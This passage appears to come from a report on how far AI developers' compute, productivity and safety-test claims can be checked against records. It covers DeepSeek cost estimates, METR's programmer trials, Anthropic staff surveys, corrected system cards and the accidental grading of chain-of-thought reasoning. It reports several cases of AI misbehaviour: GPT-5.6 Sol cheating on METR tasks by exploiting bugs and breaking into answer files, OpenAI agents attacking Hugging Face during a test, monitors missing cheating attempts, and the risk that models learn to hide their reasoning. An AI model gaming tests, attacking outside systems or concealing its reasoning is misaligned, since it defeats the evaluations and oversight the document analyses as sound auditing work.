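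Patel and colleagues at the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis called the $6 million headline figure wrong. They said that citing it was like quoting the price of one component as the cost of the whole product. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history, and put its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. They argued that new techniques take months of staff time and many trial runs. One of V3's main innovations, a way of using less memory for long texts, had taken several months to develop.

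The headline was misleading, but DeepSeek had stated the exclusions itself. The two sides were describing different things. The $1.6 billion isn't the cost of V3 either, because DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two companies use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. SemiAnalysis also made its estimates without DeepSeek's accounts.

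There is no standard ratio between the compute used for a training run and the compute used for a whole project. Strubell and colleagues found from the logs of one of their own projects that they had run 4,789 jobs over 172 days, for a total of 239,942 chip-hours. Training a single model took 120 chip-hours, so the whole project used about 2,000 times as much. Patterson and colleagues mention a Google project where the exploratory work used only about as much compute as the final training. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, outside estimates of the full cost of the V3 project range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

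The Commission's rule also excludes failed experiments, so DeepSeek's scope is closer than its critics' to what the EU counts. The main omission may be the computation used to generate training material with another DeepSeek model, which the table doesn't list separately. V3 would still probably be below 10^25 FLOP, because the omitted computation would have to be twice the reported amount to reach that threshold.

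The figures became less accurate as other people repeated them. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* attributed the $6 million and the 2,048 chips to R1, a later model that DeepSeek built on V3. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a framework for checking AI-written research reports, includes the claim that V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours, a thousand times the actual number. An AI fact-checker caught the mistake but wrongly said that DeepSeek's paper didn't give the $5.6 million figure. A human annotator marked the original claim as right, but a final review agreed with the AI.

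### An estimate of R1 before DeepSeek published the cost

R1 provides a better test of outside estimates, because Epoch AI published one before DeepSeek disclosed its own figure. DeepSeek had turned V3 into R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to each question and training favours the ones that score well. Epoch AI estimated the first round of this training from the number of answers:

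8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

At 8 operations per parameter per token and 37 billion parameters, that comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI used 8 instead of the usual 6 because generating text with V3's design takes an unusual amount of compute.

Epoch AI took the number of training steps and the length of the answers from R1's paper. The paper didn't give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so Epoch AI took those from DeepSeek's earlier work. It warned that 512 questions per step was also plausible, which would halve the result. Its final estimate of the cost of turning V3 into R1 was about $1 million, which it thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

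DeepSeek later added its own figures to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training R1-Zero, the product of the first round, took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and training R1 took about another 80 hours on the same number of chips. Preparing some of the training data took 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour, so Epoch AI's estimate was about 3.4 times too high. Epoch AI had given no confidence label, but an error of that size falls just outside the "Confident" band and well inside the "Likely" one.

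DeepSeek's figure for the first round alone comes to about $203,000, a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for that round. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of operations must also have been too high. At the peak speed Epoch AI had assumed, 512 chips running for 198 hours could perform at most 5.5 × 10^23 operations, and no large training run gets close to peak speed. If the published hours are correct, R1-Zero probably involved fewer or shorter answers than Epoch AI had assumed.

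Patel and colleagues had argued that DeepSeek left the compute out of the R1 paper because the figure would reveal more chips than it had publicly suggested. The 512 chips DeepSeek eventually reported are a quarter of the number it had used for V3, which counts against their claim, although the 512 figure comes from DeepSeek alone.

The new figure is also easy to misread. The three items add up to the full $294,000, so it excludes the experiments that DeepSeek ran first, with a smaller model on other chips. It also excludes the base model, V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes the $294,000 as an addition to the roughly $6 million for that model.

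### Whether an insider would do better from memory

The largest errors here came from not knowing what the developer had run. Strubell and colleagues assumed that Google had searched with a large model, and Epoch AI had to guess how many answers R1 produced. Engineers on those projects would probably have known both facts without looking them up. An engineer who remembers the chips, the length of the run and the number format could make an estimate that would qualify as "Confident" under Epoch AI's rules, even if she had to guess the utilisation.

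This comparison doesn't put an upper limit on the error of an employee answering from memory, though. An outsider who copies 14.8 trillion tokens from a paper is using a written figure, while an engineer might remember the number her team had planned. A policy officer who never worked on the model may know no more than a careful outsider, and may not have read the technical paper as closely.

These cases also can't show how large the error in an outside estimate typically is, because there are few of them and people noticed them because they were unusual. Google published several pages correcting an 88-fold error, and DeepSeek's costs attracted attention because they seemed impossibly low. An outside estimate that is 10 per cent off is much less likely to prompt anyone to publish a comparison.

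## Experiments comparing what staff estimate with recorded work

The engineers who trained a model know facts about it that outsiders have to guess, but they can still misjudge their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 study from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Becker, Rush and colleagues asked 16 programmers how AI tools had affected the time their work took. The programmers thought the tools had cut it by about 20 per cent, but their own time notes showed an increase of about 19 per cent.

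### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

The trial ran from February to June 2025. The programmers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour to do work they had planned anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. They listed their tasks in advance, broke up the bigger ones, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. The tasks took two hours on average.

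The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the programmer could use AI on each task. The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI not allowed. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

After each task, the programmers wrote down how long they had actively worked on it, including any changes a reviewer asked for. They usually recorded their screens as well. To compare the two groups of tasks, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

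ln T = α + β · A + δ · ln F

T is the time the task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, included to adjust for differences in difficulty between tasks. The change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, so an increase of 19 per cent corresponds to a β of about 0.174. Without the adjustment, the tasks with AI took 34 per cent longer, partly because the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in that group.

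The researchers interviewed the programmers between one day and about six weeks after their last task. In an exit survey, they also asked how much AI had changed the time the tasks took, with 2 meaning twice as fast and 0.5 twice as slow. They had separately asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the answers work out as follows:

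| | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured | +19% | 119 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the measured change runs from +2 to +39 per cent, so the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain. Even the bottom of the range, though, is 22 percentage points from what the programmers believed.

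### Why the notes were better than the estimates

The "measured" times are also self-reported. As a check, Becker and colleagues recalculated the slowdown from the length of the screen recordings and got 25 per cent, compared with 24 per cent from the self-reported times for the same tasks. For a different analysis, they had excluded recordings whose length differed from the self-reported time by more than 20 per cent. If they did the same here, that would explain some of the agreement. Still, the recordings provide no evidence that the self-reported times were biased against AI.

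The same programmers gave good answers in their time notes and bad ones in the exit survey. A time note covers a single task that the programmer has just finished. For the exit survey, each programmer had to sum up about 15 tasks and estimate how long those done with AI would have taken without it, which nobody had a record of because that work never happened.

Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem, since some of the interviews took place within days of the work. The programmers' estimate of 20 per cent is close to the 24 per cent they had forecast, so perhaps they mostly repeated their expectations. They may also have confused effort with time. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69 per cent kept using Cursor after the trial.

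The programmers were wrong about AI's average effect, but their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. AI also didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant wrote that he had held back important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The trial may therefore have missed work where AI helped more. This is a good reason to doubt that the tools slowed programmers down in general, but it does less to explain the mistaken estimates, because the survey question covered only the tasks in the trial.

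### From programming speed to compute figures

An engineer who remembers that a training run used 16,000 chips may have seen that number many times, and she doesn't have to imagine an alternative. Her error should therefore usually be smaller than the programmers' was. Their time notes are a closer comparison for a compute report. The programmers wrote these notes soon after the work, which seems to have made them fairly accurate.

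Even so, people can misreport simple facts. After METR published the paper, one programmer told METR that they had misreported their earlier experience with Cursor, which was in fact more than 100 hours. In the original analysis, only one person had more than 50 hours' experience, and that person appeared to be about 25 per cent faster with AI. Correcting the error added the second programmer's tasks to this group and brought the group's estimated speedup to roughly zero.

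The trial is more relevant to safety testing. If a developer asks biologists whether a model helped them plan an experiment faster, the biologists have to make the same kind of comparison as the programmers did. A log of the session can show what the model wrote and how long the biologists took, but the developer needs a control group to find out how long they would have taken without the model.

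No launch or fine depended on the programmers' answers, so they had little motive to mislead anyone. Staff answering a regulator might take more care, or might lean towards the answer that suits their employer.

### The follow-up

The tools in the trial are now old, and METR began a second experiment with newer ones in August 2025. In it, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in total. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time by 18 per cent for the original programmers (confidence interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase) and by 4 per cent for the new ones (from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase).

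METR considers these results unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger than the measured one. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* gives a speed-up of 20 per cent under assumptions deliberately chosen to produce a high estimate, compared with about 6 per cent overall in METR's data.

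The programmers' notes of how long they spent on tasks had also become less dependable. Some programmers now left an AI agent to work on one task while they did another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken, so the notes no longer measured the same thing as they had in early 2025.

METR hasn't repeated the comparison between estimated and measured times, and it knows of no other study that has compared them for the same people using the same measure. The gap of 39 percentage points is therefore based on 16 programmers.

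### Staff surveys and a safety threshold

Anthropic has used staff estimates to help decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. The concern is that a model able to do AI research could greatly speed up the development of more powerful models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, already had a section on an "internal model use survey". By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

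METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey, whose key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as sixteen who put it at 1 per cent.

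Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

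Contacting only those five people was a bigger problem than the "minor issue" METR called it. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, but nobody asked them to reconsider, so the number of people who thought the model was close to the threshold could fall but not rise. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, though it found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

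The survey's wording may have biased answers in the same direction. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a level on Anthropic's scale of safety precautions, and staff learned at the start that their answers would help decide whether the model belonged at that level. The table containing the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

If Anthropic's staff overrate AI as the programmers did, their answers would tend to make a model look closer to the threshold than it is. That error would be on the cautious side and would support Anthropic's conclusion. But the trial can't show which way the staff's errors went, because the programmers were judging work they had finished, while Anthropic's staff had to predict what a new model could do with better software.

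METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests rather than the survey, and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field of research. For the survey, it recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

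Later results may be hard to compare with this one because the threshold has changed. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic reworded its thresholds, including the one for automating AI research, in its August 2026 report.

### Speed, value and lines of code

Anthropic's survey for Claude Opus 4.5 also had fewer than 20 respondents, but the company polled 130 people on Slack for Claude Mythos Preview. According to gentic.news, the median respondent in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, apparently the same poll, estimated that the model increased their output about fourfold.

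A larger sample doesn't help if people interpret the question differently. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Someone might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week and count this as a huge increase in speed, even though they would never have built it without AI.

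Looking back a year, respondents estimated the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR's first trial, which was under way at that time, found a slowdown, but it involved different people and measured time rather than value, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may be unusual in other ways.

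METR suggests that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers instead of individual staff. Productivity researchers may well give better answers, but the earlier tests of managers' knowledge of their own companies give little reason to expect that managers would.

Companies can also measure how much work their staff produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. That figure doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but more code isn't necessarily more progress. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote 47 per cent more code with AI, relative to how long they had expected the tasks to take without it, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Anyone who judged their productivity by the amount of code would have concluded that AI was helping, even though the tasks took longer.

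### An index built from work records

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3 the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its research at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at AL5.

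IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company calculated this:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed.
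4. A separate Claude model then rated the level of automation.

Using work records avoids asking staff to remember six months of work, and the sample is far larger than 16 people. But the records don't include an automation level, so someone has to decide where "collaborates" ends and "leads" begins. Anthropic had its own models decide this when rating work done by Claude.

A small shift in that boundary would change the result. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3. If the grader had rated a tenth of that AL3 work one level too low, the share that Claude leads would be about 32 per cent instead of 26. The grader could equally have rated work too high. Using a separate model doesn't rule out a bias that both models share.

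Some of the records also contain people's opinions. If an engineer writes on Slack that Claude did most of a task, the message records what she thought at the time, and she may have misjudged it, as METR's programmers did. If Anthropic applied its July list of tasks to February, the comparison would also leave out any work that staff had stopped doing by July.

Other figures in the same release needed less judgement. Anthropic runs an automatic monitor that checks what its AI agents are about to do. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. The software logs each block, so the figure is close to a simple count, although it doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

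The figures for computing power fall between records and estimates, because the chips' logs can give the total but someone has to decide which jobs count as safety work. In one week in July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the same figures as 6 to 12 per cent of computing resources going to "safety monitoring", a narrower category than safety work.

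Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* calls the index a prototype. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. They could rate a random sample of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and how much their ratings differ from Claude's would show how far the 26 per cent depends on who rates the tasks.

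## Safety test reports checked against logs and documents

How much of a company's research an AI model "leads" is partly a matter of opinion. Whether the company tested the model for bioweapons knowledge before releasing it is a matter of fact, and good records can settle it. Suppose a developer writes in its system card that in March it tested the release version of a model on 200 questions about bioweapons, with the safeguards switched off, and that the model got 42 per cent right. That sentence contains four claims, and each needs its own record:

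| Claim | Record that would confirm it | Problem without the record |
|---|---|---|
| The test took place in March | Dated transcripts of the model's answers | A finished test looks the same as one that staff planned and then dropped |
| It was on the release version | An identifier for the exact model file, stored with the transcripts | The score may belong to an earlier version |
| The safeguards were off | The test settings, including prompts, tools, number of attempts and length limits | A low score may only mean that the testers held the model back |
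| The model got 42 per cent right | Every answer with its mark, and the marking rules | Nobody can mark the answers again |

An engineer will probably remember that the test took place but is less likely to remember how many attempts the model had at each question, which can change the score a great deal. If a model has a one in five chance of answering each question correctly, it would score about 20 per cent with one attempt per question, and about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8^10) if the testers accept the best of ten independent attempts.

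It can be unclear which version of a model a score describes, even when the developer has excellent records. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) on Claude Opus 4.5, staff tested several snapshots from different points in the model's training, including some without safety training, and based their assessment of its capabilities on the highest score that any snapshot achieved. This is a cautious way to look for danger, but many of the dangerous-capability scores in the card may not be for the model that customers use. To find the released model's score, a reader needs to know which snapshot produced each figure.

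### Lapses that Anthropic found in its own testing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's rules on when to test models and what safeguards to apply. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry in an archive of company policies, quotes a short list of failures that Anthropic published after reviewing how well it had followed the policy. Anthropic had completed its most recent tests three days past its three-month interval. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times or asking it to reason step by step. In one subject area, staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin, or "scaling buffer", that the policy required.

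A reviewer can detect a three-day delay from the dates of the test files alone. They have to read the test settings to find the missing techniques, and they need the documents in which staff explained the design to find the missing buffer. Anthropic listed the delay alongside the other two, but it is by far the least serious. Three days hardly change what a test can detect, whereas testing without step-by-step reasoning can make a model look less capable than it is.

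The list came out in October 2024 with the second version of the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to September 2023, so no lapse can have gone unreported for more than about 13 months. Anthropic had failed to keep a commitment but hadn't necessarily made a false statement about any of the tests. Still, a reader who assumed the company was following its policy would have been wrong about the test conditions.

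### Corrected system cards

Anthropic also publishes changelogs with its system cards and risk reports, so readers can see what it first wrote and when it changed it. Some of the corrections concern the claims in the table above:

| Document | First version | Correction | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 system card | Anthropic trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test | It trained on both the public training and public test sets, after reshuffling them | At most 24 days |
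| Opus 4.6 system card | The model scored 70.7% on MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images | 70.6% | At most 10 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview risk report | Staff tried to defeat the system that monitors training | They tried to defeat one key component of it | 3 days |
| Opus 4.8 system card | The model had a limit of 1 million tokens in one test | It had an unlimited budget | 6 days |

The first version of the card had a chart of ARC-AGI-1 scores on public test puzzles that the model had been trained on. Anthropic replaced the chart with scores on a semi-private set, which it said it had not used in training. Even a perfect transcript of the public test would not have revealed the problem, because the evidence was in the training data records.

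Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 misstated a test condition, the token limit. A model with an unlimited budget can work on a problem for longer, so anyone who compared its score with that of a model limited to a million tokens would have been comparing results from different test conditions. The change to the MMMU-Pro score in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 is trivial by comparison. That card's changelog also corrects the name of a test from "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified", which matters more than it looks because scores on different versions of a test may not be comparable.

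The changelogs for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview don't identify the record behind each correction. Presumably somebody compared the published text with the settings or the training data. The speed of the corrections suggests that the records were easy to find and that the errors came from copying or summarizing. But the errors corrected quickly may also be the easiest to spot, such as a wrong number in a document that thousands of people read in its first week.

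Some corrections depend on outside reviewers. The unanswered question in Anthropic's staff survey became known only through the company's correspondence with METR. METR (2026) was still waiting for the correction when it published its review on 8 May, more than two months after Anthropic's report.

### When training records contradicted earlier accounts

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Safety testers read it for signs that a model is cheating or has detected that it is being tested. The chain of thought is less informative if the model has learned to omit incriminating reasoning, which could happen if reinforcement learning rewarded or penalized its contents. Developers therefore try to hide the chain of thought from the grader, the software that scores the model's work during this training.

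In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card to clarify that it was still not training on the chain of thought. Two months later, in the card for Opus 4.6, it disclosed a technical error that had exposed some of that model's reasoning to the grader. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this affected less than 0.01 per cent of samples, concentrated near the end of training. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed another error, which had exposed the reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

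The February account of Opus 4.6 therefore left out most of the problem, and the correction appeared about two months later. If the share for Opus 4.6 was also around 8 per cent, the exposure was at least 800 times what Anthropic first disclosed. The company doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning.

In an earlier case, the grader could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, attributes this to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid it, and credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up the miscommunication. Someone at Anthropic who answered from memory could have sincerely described a rule that colleagues on another team weren't following.

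Redwood thinks that checking 100 random samples of what the grader received would probably have caught the 8 per cent error. The arithmetic supports this. If a share s of the episodes has the fault, the chance of finding at least one faulty episode among 100 is:

1 − (1 − s)^100

| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance of finding it in 100 samples |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% |
| 1.5% | 78% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

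A checker would need about 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of finding the smallest of these faults. Redwood suggests an automatic test for such cases, in which software changes only the reasoning and checks whether the grader's score changes. It estimates that a person could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, although it calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. The person would also have to know that exposed reasoning was a fault, and the Opus 4 case suggests that this wasn't always clear.

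In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. It cited the reasoning of OpenAI's models, which seemed to disclose misbehaviour quite readily, and it had heard that some OpenAI staff were working hard to keep the reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect this kind of training automatically and scanned its past training runs with it. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the scan found that graders had received the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the episodes.

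The OpenAI staff may well have worked as hard as Redwood had heard, and may have believed they had succeeded. The training records already contained evidence that they hadn't, but finding it took a search built for that purpose. A regulator who had asked OpenAI a few months earlier would probably have received an honest but incorrect answer.

OpenAI also investigated whether the error had done any harm. It found no easily measured difference in the scores graders gave when they could see the reasoning, and a standard measure of how much the reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that serious harm was unlikely, and said the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about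 releasing the models.

The remaining concern is rare events. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes and is penalized for it only there. That is about 15 episodes in a million (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip). Whether so few episodes could teach a model to hide something depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did in total. OpenAI treats that compute figure as a commercial secret, so outsiders could not fully judge the safety claim.

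### Incidents that developers noticed late

People can only recall what somebody noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. For at least a week, an OpenAI employee truthfully describing the test from memory could have left out the attack, the most important event in the test.

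The victim went public four days before the developer connected the attack with its own test. The developer had better records because it ran the agents, but those records didn't help until someone knew to look at them. Records of what the agents did evidently survived, since METR's *Featured Research* lists an independent investigation of their behaviour and reasoning, dated 26 August.

Anthropic had a less dramatic version of this problem with Mythos Preview. It acknowledged that when it first let staff use the model, it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed". The most worrying behaviour appeared later, when employees used the model for complex tasks, rather than in the formal tests. Monitoring during training had picked up loosely similar behaviour, but staff couldn't tell whether it would carry over to real work. Anthropic had a relevant record and had read it, but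 hadn't understood its significance.

A system card that Anthropic had written at the time of that decision could have reported every test correctly and still given too favourable a picture. This is one reason why Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside review of developers' practices, recommends assessing the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely.

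### Three results from the same test

Complete logs don't always produce a single answer. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

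METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task doesn't allow. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
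| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

In an invented example, a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It completes eight honestly, cheats on four and fails the other eight. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50 per cent, so this length is above the model's horizon by the first method, at it by the second and below it by the third.

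The effect on the real result was much larger because the cheating affected the long tasks that provide most of the information. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of those tasks. The longest tasks take a person about a day, so a horizon of 71 or 270 hours comes from extending the trend well beyond anything METR tested.

Counting an attempt as a success when the model broke into the answer file exaggerates its programming skill, because it hasn't shown that it can do the task. Counting the attempt as a failure may be too harsh, because the model showed some skill by getting in and might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving such attempts out avoids both problems, but it assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest.

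METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Although it ran the test itself and had the transcripts, it based its main conclusion, that the model wasn't far ahead of others, partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

Someone also has to decide which attempts were cheating. Anthropic tested part of its monitoring system on realistic examples of models cheating in training, and about 90 per cent of the examples triggered alarms often enough to count as a severe issue. In one example it missed, a model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, which would have been cheating if it had worked. The monitor classified this as "wasted / inefficient tool usage". The transcript was accurate and complete, but a count of cheating based on the monitor's labels would have been wrong.

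### Missing details and the error rate

Some statements are too vague to check against any record. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Google DeepMind make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable. If a developer says a model is below a threshold that has no measurable definition, an auditor with every transcript still cannot check the claim. The institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the company's executives, which makes it hard to know whose sign-off to look for.

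Reviews of this kind measure how much developers disclose and how good their procedures look from outside. They can't show how often a disclosed statement is wrong, so a developer with a detailed but careless system card may do better than one with a short, accurate card.

Published corrections can't provide an error rate either. Suppose two developers each make 1,000 statements about their tests. The first makes 20 errors, notices ten and publicly corrects all ten. The second makes 60 errors, notices six and publicly corrects three. The first developer has published more corrections, although the second made three times as many errors. Most of the corrections described here are Anthropic's, which may only reflect its habit of publishing changelogs.

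A usable error rate would require the same approach as the household record checks. Someone would have to draw a random sample of statements from system cards, including ones that nobody doubts, and compare each with the developer's files. If three out of 100 statements were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 1 and 8 per cent. No one appears to have done this for AI safety tests. To catch omitted tests, the checker would also have to take the tests recorded in the files and look for each one on the card.

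### How much outside evaluators could see

METR has reviewed several models and risk reports with different kinds of access. In each case it could examine some things directly and had to rely on the developer's staff for others:

| Review | What METR could examine directly | What staff told METR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | The model's reasoning during tests | Answers to an "assurance checklist" |
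| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Drafts with nothing blacked out | Further evidence, in writing and in conversation |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, 2026 | The full report and a draft of an internal review | Answers to more than two dozen questions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | The final model, another version called "railfree", and the models' reasoning | Answers to a questionnaire, and details of internal incidents |

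METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two kinds of evidence about GPT-5, an automated review of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a checklist. The review revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that these results weren't misleading. METR removed the checklist's details and exact wording from the published report, so the public can't judge how much confidence the answers deserved. Sato, a METR staff member, confirmed the redactions and said they didn't affect the conclusions.

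The checklist covers things that METR couldn't learn by testing the model. An evaluator can read a model's reasoning but can't tell from it whether a grader saw similar reasoning during training. In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR listed not training against the chain of thought as one of OpenAI's reassuring practices, but OpenAI's own scan had shown that the practice failed for some of its GPT-5.4 models. The reliability of a written assurance on this point depends on how well OpenAI's staff searched for such failures before giving it.

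Documents gave METR a better chance of finding mistakes in Anthropic's reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the redacted and unredacted drafts and followed up on individual arguments. For its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, so it could judge whether the removed text changed the argument, which readers of the public report couldn't do. METR (2026) thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

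These documents were mostly accounts that Anthropic's staff had already written, so an error could pass to METR unless somebody checked the underlying logs. Unlike with a bare assurance, METR could compare the documents with one another and ask about the differences. It learned of the unanswered survey question this way.

Access to records doesn't guarantee that an evaluator can publish what it finds. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said that they were checking for confidential information and that no conclusions had changed, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public material. METR asked readers not to treat the review as formal oversight. Anthropic released its pilot report with METR's review and a critique by Anthropic staff, and disclosed that its authors disagreed with some of the reviewers' concerns.

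A later exercise gave METR more independence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could remove non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little to do with its main assessment.

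Any participant could also leave without explanation before approving the use of its information. A company whose records contradicted its public statements would have had good reason to leave, and readers of the report can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

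## Ways to verify a compute claim

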